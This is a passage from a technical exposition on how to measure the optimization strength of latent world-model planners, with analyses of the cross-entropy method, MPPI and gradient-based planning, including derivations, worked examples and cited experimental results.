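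The formulas depend on the assumption about ties. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their example has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. When $N$ is large, the best of $N$ is almost always the good one. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or one bit, but the value of the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

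### Thirteen bits and fifty numbers

A plan in the running example consists of 50 numbers. Suppose a plan works only if each number falls within one particular window 1% as wide as its range. A uniformly random plan succeeds with probability $(1/100)^{50}$, so finding a working plan takes $50 \log_2 100 \approx 332$ bits, or about $10^{100}$ random tries. A search of 13.1 bits, spread evenly over the 50 numbers, provides only 0.26 bits per number, enough to narrow each one to about 83% of its range.

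The planner doesn't need to find one particular plan, so the search is less hopeless than this comparison suggests. Tian and colleagues found that on TwoRoom, the embeddings before and after a block of five actions can be used to recover the sum of the actions almost perfectly, but contain no useful information about the individual actions. Any two blocks with the same sum are practically interchangeable, so only ten sums matter, two for each of five blocks. Specifying them at the same precision would take 66 bits.

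Without a wall, the task doesn't require fixing even all ten sums, because the objective depends only on the dot's final position, which is two numbers. Fixing both to within 1% takes 13.3 bits, almost exactly what choosing the best of 9,000 random plans provides. If a window of 10% on each axis is enough, one random plan in a hundred succeeds and the task needs under 7 bits. These figures treat the sums as uniform. Random sums cluster around the middle, so nearby goals take fewer bits and distant ones take more. A wall raises the requirement because the dot also has to go through the door, but the total stays far below 332 bits.

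### The gap and the budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of complete optimization concerns the gap between the cost of the returned plan and the lowest cost of any available plan. The number of bits doesn't determine this gap. A plan that beats all but one in 9,000 may be nearly optimal if the best plans have similar costs, or far from optimal if a few very rare plans are much better.

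Nobody knows the lowest possible predicted cost on a real task, but we can bound how far the returned plan is above it. Cost can't be negative, so the gap is at most the returned plan's predicted cost. Any plan with a lower predicted cost gives a lower bound on the gap. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) gets one by using the planner's own cost to score a known solution, the recorded actions that produced the goal image. On one Push-T task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091 and the best of 900 recorded candidates had a predicted cost of 0.33, so that candidate was between 0.24 and 0.33 above the optimum. In 17 of 20 Push-T tasks that the planner failed, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates.

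Comparing the planner's choice with a known solution can reveal a large gap between that choice and the best plan. It can't show that the gap is small, because even if the known solution scores worse than the planner's choice, a third plan might score better than both. The gap is measured in squared embedding distance, so a gap of 0.24 in one model can't be compared with a gap of 0.24 in another.

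The search budget is much easier to report, but it measures how much the planner searches, and extra search improves results by varying amounts. In *WA-JEPA* (2026), LeWM with 300 candidates per round solved 14% of Push-T problems after one round and 94% after ten. Increasing the number of rounds from ten to thirty tripled the planning time, from 345 to 1,047 milliseconds, but solved no additional problems.

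### Choosing the base distribution

Both bits and KL are relative to a base distribution, and the choice of that distribution can change the result more than any plausible change to the search. Suppose a planner draws 25 horizontal moves independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the goal is at least 25 units to the right. Because random moves mostly cancel, their sum has a standard deviation of only 5, so about one plan in 3.5 million reaches the goal, which corresponds to 21.7 bits. If the planner instead holds each action for five steps, as Singh's does, the sum has a standard deviation of 11.2, and one plan in 79 reaches the goal, which corresponds to 6.3 bits.

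Yudkowsky noticed a human version of this problem. People give little credit to a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it, because their own minds would produce it without noticeable effort. Walking through the door shows a lot of optimization compared with random twitches, but almost none compared with the routes humans take through a building.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is harder in the desert than in Berkeley, but measuring how much harder requires first knowing how likely a taco is to turn up in each place without any effort. The difficulty is smaller for a planner, because its code specifies the distribution of its first batch of samples. The number of bits is therefore well defined, but it still isn't comparable between planners that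 start from different distributions.

### Hard cases

Four artificial cases show where the measures come apart. The first three rows of the table assume best-of-9,000 sampling.

| Case | Optimization power | KL divergence | Gap | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan has the same cost | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 9,000 plans |
| One plan in a billion works and the rest tie | 0 bits, or 30 in the rare runs that find it | Almost 0 | Maximal, unless the search finds it | 9,000 plans |
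| Half of all plans are perfect | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 9,000 plans |
| A short search starts from an excellent proposal | Few bits relative to the proposal, many relative to random plans | Same as for bits | Small | Very small |

With a flat cost, any plan is optimal, so the gap is zero and a planner that does nothing looks perfect. The KL measure also fails on a flat cost if the planner uses the cross-entropy method. *IMWM* (2026) describes this method as fitting a new Gaussian to the 30 lowest-cost plans in each round by maximum likelihood. On a flat cost those 30 are a random selection, but chance still shifts and narrows the Gaussian. For 50 independent numbers, the expected divergence after 30 rounds is about 52 nats, or 74 bits, although the search has not improved the plan.

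In the needle-in-a-haystack case, best-of-9,000 finds the working plan about once in 110,000 runs. Sampling near the best plans so far doesn't help when they are all equally bad. *IMWM* analyzes an idealized case of this kind, in which so small a share of plans work that a limited number of queries is unlikely to find one. Its planner instead starts from a demonstration retrieved from recorded data. When half of all plans are perfect, no optimizer can exert more than one bit of optimization, so the measure can't distinguish an ideal search from one that tries a handful of plans.

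*LePlanner* (2026) trains a network to propose and revise plans. It uses 20 predictor steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method, yet it beat that method in all four environments, solving 94% of Push-T problems and 100% of those in its two-room task. Judged by predictor steps alone, it would be one of the weakest planners in the literature. Most of the optimization happened during training, and neither the step count nor the bits measured relative to the network's own proposals include it.

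Jia and colleagues found a smaller version of the same effect. Adding recorded action sequences to the final set of candidates increased the number of evaluations by 1 to 2% but raised the number of Push-T episodes that DINO-WM solved from 62 to 78 out of 96. Anyone who wants to limit a planner by capping its evaluations therefore also has to control where its candidates come from.

### Strength in the model and strength in the world

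Every formula above uses the predicted cost. Replacing it with the true cost $c$ gives a different quantity, the strength of the search in the world:

$$\mathrm{OP}_{\text{world}}(a) = -\log_2 \Pr_{a' \sim p}\big[c(a') \le c(a)\big].$$

One can estimate a search's strength in the world by executing many random plans in a simulator and counting how many do at least as well as the planner's choice. The catastrophes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe require this kind of strength.

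Gao and colleagues discuss a simple model in which the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed. The real share of the apparent gain then equals the true value's share of the score's variance. If predicted costs vary as much from error as from real differences between plans, half of the gain is real. A plan with 13.1 bits when measured by predicted cost would, on average, have a true cost that about one random plan in 220 would match or beat, which is 7.8 bits.

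In this model, more search always helps, though the true score rises less than the learned score. When Gao and colleagues optimized language models, the true score fell beyond some point while the learned score kept rising, so the errors can't have been of the simple kind this model assumes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. It proves that in many such cases the true gain shrinks to zero as optimization of the score continues, and that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this.

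Jia and colleagues show that if a planner's prediction errors have a typical size $\sigma$ and are independent of the true costs, the plan with the lowest predicted cost among $N$ fixed candidates has an expected true cost at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above that of the best candidate. With 9,000 candidates, this bound is $8.5\sigma$. It is reassuring only if errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, and on Metaworld they evidently aren't. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from the image the simulator reached, a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time. When they computed it from the model's prediction, the figure was 54%, barely above chance. A planner could therefore gain many bits as measured by predicted cost but almost none as measured by true cost.

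A stronger search can even produce a worse outcome. In one scene in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a learned planner that updated its plan four times chose one with a predicted cost of 19.7 and completed the task. With eight or twelve updates, it found a plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. The longer search would count as stronger whether measured by bits, gap or budget. All such reversals in the experiment came from this scene, one of eight tested.

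## Search by sampling with the cross-entropy method and MPPI

The released latent planners search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The most similar method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which comes from robotics. Both repeatedly draw random plans around a current guess, score them in the model, and move the guess toward the plans that scored well. They differ in how they turn the scores into a new guess, which affects how far each can get from its starting point.

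### The cross-entropy method step by step

Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, trace CEM to a technique from the 1990s for estimating the probabilities of rare events. As a planner, it keeps a Gaussian distribution over plans, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a width (standard deviation) $\sigma_i$ for each number $a_i$ in the plan. Each round has four steps:

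1. Draw $M$ plans from the current Gaussian.
2. Run each plan through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the $K$ plans with the lowest predicted cost, the elites.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_i^{(k)} - \mu_i\big)^2.$$

After the last round, the planner returns the mean. The released planner for Wall and TwoRoom runs 30 rounds with $M = 300$ and $K = 30$.

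*Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) gives a version of step 4 that fits a full covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together as well as the width for each one. Planners usually fit only the widths. Both versions use the costs only to rank the candidates, so squaring every predicted cost would leave the elites and the plan unchanged.

CEM returns the mean of its elite samples, and as Pinneri and colleagues point out, the standard method executes this plan without evaluating it. This is harmless if the cost is convex, because the cost of an average can't exceed the average of the costs. The mean may even have a lower cost than every sample. In a plan of 50 numbers, a typical sample lies about seven standard deviations from the mean ($\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$), so it carries a lot of random jitter that averaging removes. With a non-convex cost, the mean can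 be much worse than all the elites, for instance when half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

Pinneri and colleagues propose an improved version, iCEM, which adds the mean to the samples in the last round and executes the best sequence found. Performance fell when they added the mean in every round, presumably because the Gaussian narrowed too quickly. The latent planners in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) and *Progress-JEPA* (2026) use iCEM but add the mean in every round. The *Progress-JEPA* algorithm still returns the final mean without scoring it.

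### How far the mean can travel

A simple case shows how CEM can stop far from the optimum. Suppose a plan is a single number $x$ and its cost is $-x$, so a larger number is always better. The planner can draw unlimited samples and keeps the best 10%.

The elites are then the samples more than 1.282 widths above the mean. For a normal distribution cut off at $z = 1.282$, the standard formulas give the size of the move and the new width, where $\varphi$ is the normal density:

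$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{0.1} = 1.755, \qquad \sqrt{1 + 1.755\,z - 1.755^2} = 0.411.$$

In the first round, the mean therefore moves 1.755 starting widths, and the Gaussian shrinks to 0.411 of its width. In the second round, the mean again moves 1.755 widths, but each width is now only 0.411 as large. The total is a geometric series:

$$1.755\,\big(1 + 0.411 + 0.411^2 + \cdots\big) = \frac{1.755}{1 - 0.411} \approx 2.98.$$

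The search never gets more than 2.98 starting widths from where it began, however many rounds it runs. About one plan in 700 from the starting distribution does at least that well, so the search exerts 9.4 bits of optimization power. It covers 93% of that distance in three rounds and 99% in five. The best of 9,000 random plans would reach 13.1 bits by the expected-rank measure, so on this problem CEM is weaker than drawing all its samples at once and taking the best.

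Pošík, in *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, derives the limit for any elite share. The table applies the formula to three shares.

| Elite share | Move in round one, in widths | Width kept each round | Total travel, in starting widths | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.603 | 2.01 | 5.5 bits |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.411 | 2.98 | 9.4 bits |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.311 | 3.87 | 14.2 bits |

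Stricter selection shrinks the Gaussian faster but carries it farther in total. The slope of the cost has no effect, because only the ranking of the samples counts. In *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf prove this for every monotonic cost, using UMDAc, an evolutionary algorithm with the same loop of selecting and refitting. They warn that the search may stop before it reaches the optimum, a problem called premature convergence that researchers studied long before latent planners existed. González, Lozano and Larrañaga (2002) had already analyzed UMDAc on linear and quadratic functions, with a different selection rule, in *Mathematical modelling of UMDAc algorithm with tournament selection*.

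The refit in step 4 causes this. It matches the Gaussian as closely as possible to the elites, which occupy a narrow strip at the edge of the region already sampled, so the new Gaussian is a poor guide to where to sample next.

### Floors, smoothing and a minimum within reach

A noise floor removes the limit. If the planner never lets the width fall below a tenth of its starting value, the mean keeps moving by at least 0.1755 starting widths per round. After 30 rounds it has moved 7.5 starting widths, which corresponds to about 45 bits. The search is less precise, though, because the samples never close in on a single plan.

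Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, kept the width of the sampling Gaussian constant when they used CEM to drive a model car. They did this because the controller has to replan as the situation changes at every step. The width shrinks quickly once the search settles on a good trajectory, but that trajectory can become catastrophic moments later. They tried several simple ways of widening the Gaussian again and found none that worked well in general.

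Smoothing is a common remedy for fast shrinkage. Instead of replacing the old mean and width with the new ones, the planner takes a weighted average of old and new. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) notes that this can prevent the method from converging too fast on a degenerate solution. On a linear cost it only delays the result if the planner smooths both quantities equally, as *Progress-JEPA* does. With a weight $\gamma$ on the old values, each move is $1-\gamma$ times as large and each reduction in width is also $1-\gamma$ times as large, so the total remains

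$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,1.755}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.411)} = 2.98.$$

Smoothing only the width does help. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it doubles the total to about 6 starting widths.

CEM does much better when the cost has a minimum within reach. If the minimum is two starting widths away, the mean is within 0.01 starting widths of it after two rounds. From then on, the elites lie on both sides of the minimum, and the width shrinks to about 7% of its previous value each round. If the minimum is four starting widths away, the search stops about one starting width short. Pošík similarly describes the algorithm as working when the population is in a valley and failing when it is on a slope.

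### Why longer plans loosen the limit

For a plan of 50 numbers, the limit of 2.98 holds if the cost depends on only one of them, or if the planner fits a full covariance matrix. A planner that fits a separate width for each number can go much farther when many of the numbers contribute to the cost.

Suppose the cost depends equally on $n$ numbers, as a dot's final position depends on all its moves in one direction. Selection still shifts the total by 1.755 of its standard deviations. But each number has only a small influence, so the elites vary in that number nearly as much as the other samples do. The width of each falls only by the factor

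$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{0.831}{n}},$$

where 0.831 is the share of the variance that selection removes in one dimension. For $n = 50$ the factor is 0.992. With unlimited samples, the mean travels about 47 starting widths in 30 rounds and could eventually travel 210.

In the earlier example, reaching a goal 25 units away with 25 independent horizontal moves took 21.7 bits. By the same calculation, CEM's mean reaches 17.4 units after two rounds and 24.6 after three, which takes 900 evaluations at 300 candidates per round. Later rounds can thus get far more than 13 bits from 9,000 candidates, but only if the cost leads the search in the right direction from the start, which it may not do on the way to a door.

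A small elite set also narrows the sampling distribution by chance, even when the cost is flat. With 30 elites, this chance narrowing typically shrinks the widths to about 36% of their starting values after 30 rounds.

Most of iCEM's other changes affect where the samples fall. iCEM draws noise that changes slowly over time instead of drawing each action independently, so a sampled trajectory goes farther in one direction. It also carries some elites into the next round and the next planning call, and draws fewer samples as the Gaussian narrows. Pinneri and colleagues tested it with exact simulator dynamics, so that errors in a learned model could not affect the comparison. iCEM needed 2.7 to 21.9 times fewer trajectories than standard variants to reach 90% of the best result those variants achieved with 4,000 trajectories per decision. The largest reduction was on a door-opening task with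 no reward until the door moves, where iCEM needed 45 trajectories and the best standard variant needed 985. The slowly changing noise consistently had a large effect. It changes the base distribution, so much of the improvement comes from a better starting distribution.

### MPPI step by step

MPPI also samples around a current plan, but it uses every sample and gives the better ones more weight. Let $U$ be the current plan and $\lambda > 0$ a number that engineers call the temperature. Each update has these steps:

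1. Draw $M$ random perturbations $\varepsilon^{(1)}, \dots, \varepsilon^{(M)}$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed width.
2. Run each plan $U + \varepsilon^{(m)}$ through the model and compute its cost $S^{(m)}$.
3. Give each sample the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-S^{(m)}/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-S^{(j)}/\lambda}}.$$

4. Replace $U$ with $U + \sum_m w_m \varepsilon^{(m)}$, the weighted average of the sampled plans.

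The controller executes the first action, shifts the rest of the plan forward by one step and uses it as the next starting guess. In Williams and colleagues' car experiments, a controller that drew 1,200 samples 40 times a second queried its model about 4.8 million times a second.

The temperature determines how strongly a difference in cost affects the weights. Suppose three plans have costs of 1, 2 and 5. At a temperature of 10, their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so the result is close to an ordinary average. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At 0.1, the first plan gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and MPPI becomes best-of-$M$ sampling. Williams and colleagues observe that if the temperature is so low that most samples get almost no weight, the plan can jump between solutions instead of converging.

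When CEM keeps its width fixed, the two methods differ only in their weights. CEM gives equal weight to the elites and zero weight to the other samples. MPPI's weights depend on the size of cost differences, so multiplying all costs by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. An engineer who moves MPPI to a latent model with a different scale of embedding distances therefore has to choose the temperature again.

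### The distribution that MPPI estimates

The exponential weights come from a particular optimization problem. Instead of looking for one best plan, suppose we look for the distribution $q$ over plans that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[\hat c(a)] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the base distribution. The first term favors cheap plans and the second penalizes departures from $p$. The solution is the Gibbs distribution,

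$$q^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{-\hat c(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[e^{-\hat c(a)/\lambda}\big].$$

*Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking the logarithm of $q^*$ and rearranging shows that, for any $q$, the quantity to minimize equals

$$-\lambda \ln Z + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise. So $q^*$ is the only minimizer.

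This is a softer aim than near-optimal maximization. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that $q^*$ does not spread its probability evenly over the best plans, because it also depends on the base distribution $p$. If one plan is a million times as likely as another under $p$, the second plan's cost must be about $13.8\lambda$ lower for the two to be equally likely under $q^*$.

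MPPI then replaces the distribution with its mean. Among Gaussians of the chosen width, the one centered on that mean is the closest to $q^*$ in KL divergence. Williams and colleagues call the result globally optimal in an information-theoretic sense, provided the controller can compute the average exactly. This optimality concerns how closely the Gaussian matches $q^*$, so the mean plan may not have a low cost.

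### Two routes round an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle blocks the dot's path and a plan is a single number, the size of a swerve. At −1 the dot passes on the left, at +1 it passes on the right, and anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 it hits the obstacle.

For example, if two samples, −1 and +1, have costs of 2.0 and 2.1, a temperature of 0.1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Their weighted average is −0.46, which hits the obstacle even though both samples avoid it. At a temperature of 0.01, almost all the weight goes to −1, the left route, and the average is −0.9999, which is safe.

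Lowering the temperature works here because the two routes have different costs. If their costs were equal and the base distribution were symmetric, the Gibbs distribution would give each route half the probability at any temperature. Its mean would be zero, so with unlimited samples MPPI would steer straight into the obstacle. Having few samples can help at a very low temperature, because one sample will be slightly better by luck and receive nearly all the weight.

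Repeated updates can also break the tie. If the samples come from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and width $\sigma$, and only plans very close to −1 and +1 receive weight, the new mean is $\tanh(m/\sigma^2)$. With a width below 1, a small lean to one side grows with each update until the plan settles on that side. With a width of 1 or more, the lean shrinks and the plan stays in the middle, even though the search samples both routes.

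CEM can fail in the same way when its elites fall into two groups. With 30 elites, chance moves the mean by about 0.18 in a typical round, and it usually takes several rounds for the elites to concentrate in one group. Until then the width stays large, which is a sign that the mean may be a bad plan. MPPI doesn't give this sign because its width is fixed.

### Suboptimality in smooth problems

*Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) measures how far MPPI's plan is from the true optimum without sampling error. The paper multiplies the sampling width by $\beta$ and the temperature by $\beta^2$. For a smooth problem without constraints, with one global minimum and a cost that curves upward around it, the error in the plan is of order $\beta^2$ and the excess cost is of order $\beta^4$. Halving $\beta$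 therefore cuts the error in the plan to about a quarter and the excess cost to about a sixteenth. The excess cost shrinks faster because the cost is nearly flat near the minimum, so a small error in the plan raises it very little.

These rates apply only once $\beta$ is small. In one of the paper's examples, the cost has a second, shallower valley beside the global minimum. At larger $\beta$, the Gibbs distribution puts some of its probability in that valley, which pulls the average away from the optimum. This effect vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks.

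The result suggests an algorithm that multiplies $\beta$ by a fixed factor below 1 in every round, which Homburger and colleagues call deterministic MPPI. With a factor of 0.71, as in their second experiment, each round halves the plan's predicted error. The engineer sets this schedule in advance, so an unlucky set of elites can't collapse the sampling distribution as it can in CEM.

MPPI converges to the plan that minimizes the cost plus a penalty on large actions. The penalty comes from the Gaussian base distribution, which makes large actions unlikely, and it keeps its strength relative to the cost because the distribution's width and the temperature shrink together. A planner whose only stated objective is a small distance between embeddings could therefore end up slightly short of the goal, because getting closer would take larger actions. Williams and colleagues include a setting that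 centers the base distribution on the current plan instead, so that the penalty applies only to changes from one plan to the next.

### Bounds for a finite number of samples

*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, November 2026) proves error bounds that need neither smoothness nor convexity. The bounds split the error into a part due to the temperature and a part due to using only $M$ samples. They hold when the actions are limited in range, the cost changes at a limited rate, there is exactly one best plan $a^*$, and the base distribution gives some probability to every neighborhood of $a^*$. The uniqueness assumption fails when two routes tie for best.

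The first bound concerns $a_\lambda$, the plan that MPPI would return with unlimited samples. For a plan of $n$ numbers, each at most $u_{\max}$ in size,

$$\|a_\lambda - a^*\| \le R + \frac{2\sqrt{n}\,u_{\max}}{P_r}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma_R - L r}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $P_r$ is the probability that a random plan falls within a distance $r$ of the optimum, $\gamma_R$ is the least extra cost of any plan farther than $R$ from it, and $L$ is the greatest rate at which the cost changes. The radii $r < R$ can be chosen freely as long as $\gamma_R > Lr$. As the temperature $\lambda$ falls, the exponential term vanishes and we can then choose a smaller $R$, so the plan converges to the optimum as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The excess cost also vanishes, because it is at most $L$ times the plan's distance from the optimum.

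With unlimited samples, even a poor base distribution does little harm, because the required temperature depends on the probability that a random plan lands near the optimum only through its logarithm. Take $n = 50$ and $u_{\max} = 1$, and require the exponential term to be at most 0.01. The temperature then has to be about a twelfth of the cost gap $\gamma_R - Lr$ if one random plan in a hundred lands near the optimum, and about a fifty-third if only one in $10^{20}$ does.

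The second bound shows the cost of having finitely many samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plan $a_{M,\lambda}$ that MPPI returns satisfies

$$\|a_{M,\lambda} - a_\lambda\| \le 4u_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{n}{M\delta}}\;e^{\Gamma/2}, \qquad \Gamma = \ln\!\big(1 + \chi^2(q^*\|\,p)\big) \le \frac{C^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $C$ is the largest possible cost. To keep this bound at a given size, the number of samples must grow in proportion to $e^\Gamma$. Lowering the temperature reduces the first error but concentrates $q^*$, which increases $\Gamma$ and so the second error. A base distribution that already resembles $q^*$ keeps $\Gamma$ small.

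The estimate $C^2/\lambda^2$ is very pessimistic at low temperatures. Since $e^{-\hat c/\lambda}$ never exceeds 1, its mean square can't exceed its mean, so $\Gamma$ is at most $C/\lambda$. By this bound, halving the temperature could square $e^\Gamma$, which is still a large increase.

For a latent planner, the second bound becomes uninformative quickly as $\Gamma$ grows. For a plan of 50 numbers between −1 and 1, with 9,000 samples and a 10% chance of failure, it allows an error of 0.94 even if $\Gamma$ is zero. Two such plans can be at most 14.1 apart, so once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 5.4, the bound rules out no plan. The actual error may be much smaller.

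Lei and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated four-link arm that has to move through a narrow passage. Each plan consists of 20 numbers, four torques for each of five steps. They ran a conventional optimizer many times to find a reference optimum, then compared two narrow base distributions, one centered on that optimum and the other on zero torque.

- To isolate the effect of temperature, they used 400,000 samples as a stand-in for infinitely many and tried 15 temperatures from 0.00001 to 100. Errors were smaller at low temperatures and generally smaller with the well-placed distribution.
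- With only 5,000 samples, lowering the temperature generally increased the sampling error, as the second bound predicts.
- At a fixed temperature of 7, the sampling error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$ between 500 and 50,000 samples. It was always smaller with the well-placed distribution.
- In 200 simulated runs per distribution with replanning, 5,000 samples and a temperature of 0.1, the tip of the arm approached its target and stayed near it.

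The well-placed distribution is centered on an answer that a real planner wouldn't have, so the comparison shows the most a good starting point could help. The stand-in for infinite samples may also be inaccurate at the lowest temperatures. Both distributions have a width of only 0.01, while the torque limits are between 0.06 and 0.10. If the optimum requires torques many widths from zero, even 400,000 samples around zero will include almost none near it.

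### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

The arm example reflects a general law. MPPI draws from one distribution, $p$, to estimate an average under another, $q^*$, which statisticians call importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate takes about

$$M \approx e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\|\,p)}$$

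samples. Well below that number the estimate is unreliable, and well above it the estimate is accurate.

If the base distribution is Gaussian and the cost is linear, $q^*$ is the same Gaussian shifted by $s$ standard deviations, and its divergence from the base is $s^2/2$ nats. A shift of 2.5 standard deviations takes about 23 samples. Halving the temperature doubles the shift to 5 standard deviations, which takes about 270,000 samples.

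The bound of Lei and colleagues uses the chi-squared divergence, which gives a number at least as large as the KL figure and can exceed it by an arbitrarily wide margin. For a shift of 3 widths, $1 + \chi^2$ is about 8,100, while $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is 90. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that KL averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare samples with very large weights.

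A simple argument shows why $M$ samples can't represent a more distant target. Before weighting, each sample counts for $1/M$. The divergence of the weights from this equal weighting is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \ln(M w_m) = \ln M - H(w) \le \ln M,$$

where $H(w) = -\sum_m w_m \ln w_m$ is the entropy of the weights, which is never negative. The maximum occurs when one sample has all the weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses a bound of this kind to derive necessary sample sizes. So 300 samples can express at most 5.7 nats of reweighting and 9,000 at most 9.1. CEM, with its equal weights on 30 of 300 samples, expresses 2.3 nats in every round.

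This limit applies to a single update. A planner that moves its Gaussian and samples again can go much farther, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. A shift of 5 widths is 12.5 nats in one step. In five steps of one width, each step is 0.5 nats, small enough to estimate reasonably well from a few dozen samples. But splitting the search into steps helps only if every intermediate plan leads toward the goal, so it doesn't help when progress requires a jump to a plan that no nearby plans lead toward.

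### What it takes to reach the optimum

CEM as planners use it has no general guarantee of reaching the global optimum. It may stop early on a slope because its sampling width collapses, and it may settle in the wrong valley if there are several. It does well if the starting Gaussian covers the region around the best plan and the cost falls toward that region from most sampled points. Theorists have proved global convergence for altered versions, including one in *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2018). *Cross-Entropic Learning of a Machine for the Decision* credits Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein with convergence results that require changes to the method, particularly to the share of samples it selects. Neither result covers a planner that keeps 30 of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and then stops.

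MPPI at a fixed temperature generally misses the optimum even with unlimited samples, because it returns the mean of a distribution that still has some spread. With a fixed base distribution, MPPI converges to the best plan if that plan is unique, the base distribution covers it, the temperature goes to zero, and the number of samples grows fast enough as the temperature falls. Finding a plan that takes 66 bits to specify, such as the ten movement sums in TwoRoom at 1% precision, would take on the order of $10^{20}$ samples in a single update.

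If the base distribution moves with the plan, repeated updates avoid that number, but they turn MPPI into a local search. With unlimited samples, each update is a gradient step on a smoothed version of the cost,

$$U \leftarrow U - \frac{\Sigma}{\lambda}\nabla F(U), \qquad F(U) = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[e^{-\hat c(U+\varepsilon)/\lambda}\big],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the perturbations. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* develops this view, and *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a similar one. The smoothing can erase small dips that would trap an ordinary gradient method. If a large valley remains, though, the updates can settle in it without ever reaching a better one elsewhere.

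Lei and colleagues assume that the controller knows exactly how the system responds to its actions, and they leave model errors to future work. In a latent planner, all these guarantees would apply only to the predicted cost.

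## Search by gradient descent

CEM and MPPI use the world model only to predict the cost of a plan. Because the model is a neural network, a program can also compute how the predicted cost would change if any number in the plan changed slightly. Gradient planning uses this information to improve the plan directly. The idea is decades old in control engineering, but with learned world models it has often done worse than sampling. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that its planner is the first of this kind to outperform its sampling-based equivalent. The planner starts from a trained policy's proposals, reuses earlier plans and penalizes uncertain predictions.

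### Gradient planning step by step

Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Draw a starting plan at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run the plan through the predictor and compute the distance from the final embedding to the goal.
3. Work backward through the same computation to get the slope of that distance with respect to every action.
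4. Move every action a little way downhill, and repeat from step 2.

In the notation used so far, the slope for the action at step $t$ is

$$\nabla_{a_t}\hat c = 2\,B_t^\top A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top \cdots A_{H-1}^\top\,(\hat z_H - z_g).$$

The matrix $B_t$ describes how the prediction at step $t$ responds to the action, and $A_k$ describes how the prediction at step $k$ responds to the embedding it starts from. Read from right to left, the formula passes the remaining error at the goal back through each later step to the action.

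Suppose a dot on a line starts at 0, the goal is at 6, and a plan is three moves that add up. With all three moves at zero, the squared distance to the goal is 36, and its slope with respect to each move is −12. A step size of 0.1 raises each move to 1.2, so the dot ends at 3.6 and the squared distance falls to 5.76. The next step takes the dot to 5.04 and the squared distance to 0.92. With a step size above 1/3, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and the search would diverge.

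Many gradient planners use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps so that a number with a shallow slope moves about as far as one with a steep slope. When the system executed a single plan to the end on Push-T, Parthasarathy and colleagues' planner solved 38% of problems with plain gradient descent and 54% with Adam. CEM solved 78% with the same DINO-WM model.

With settings of 100 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.2, each number in the plan can move roughly 20 times the width of the starting distribution. CEM's mean stops after about three widths when the cost is linear in a single number. A gradient planner has no such limit, so it can move much farther in the direction that lowers the cost, including far outside the range of actions in the training data.

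### Local minima, flat regions and long rollouts

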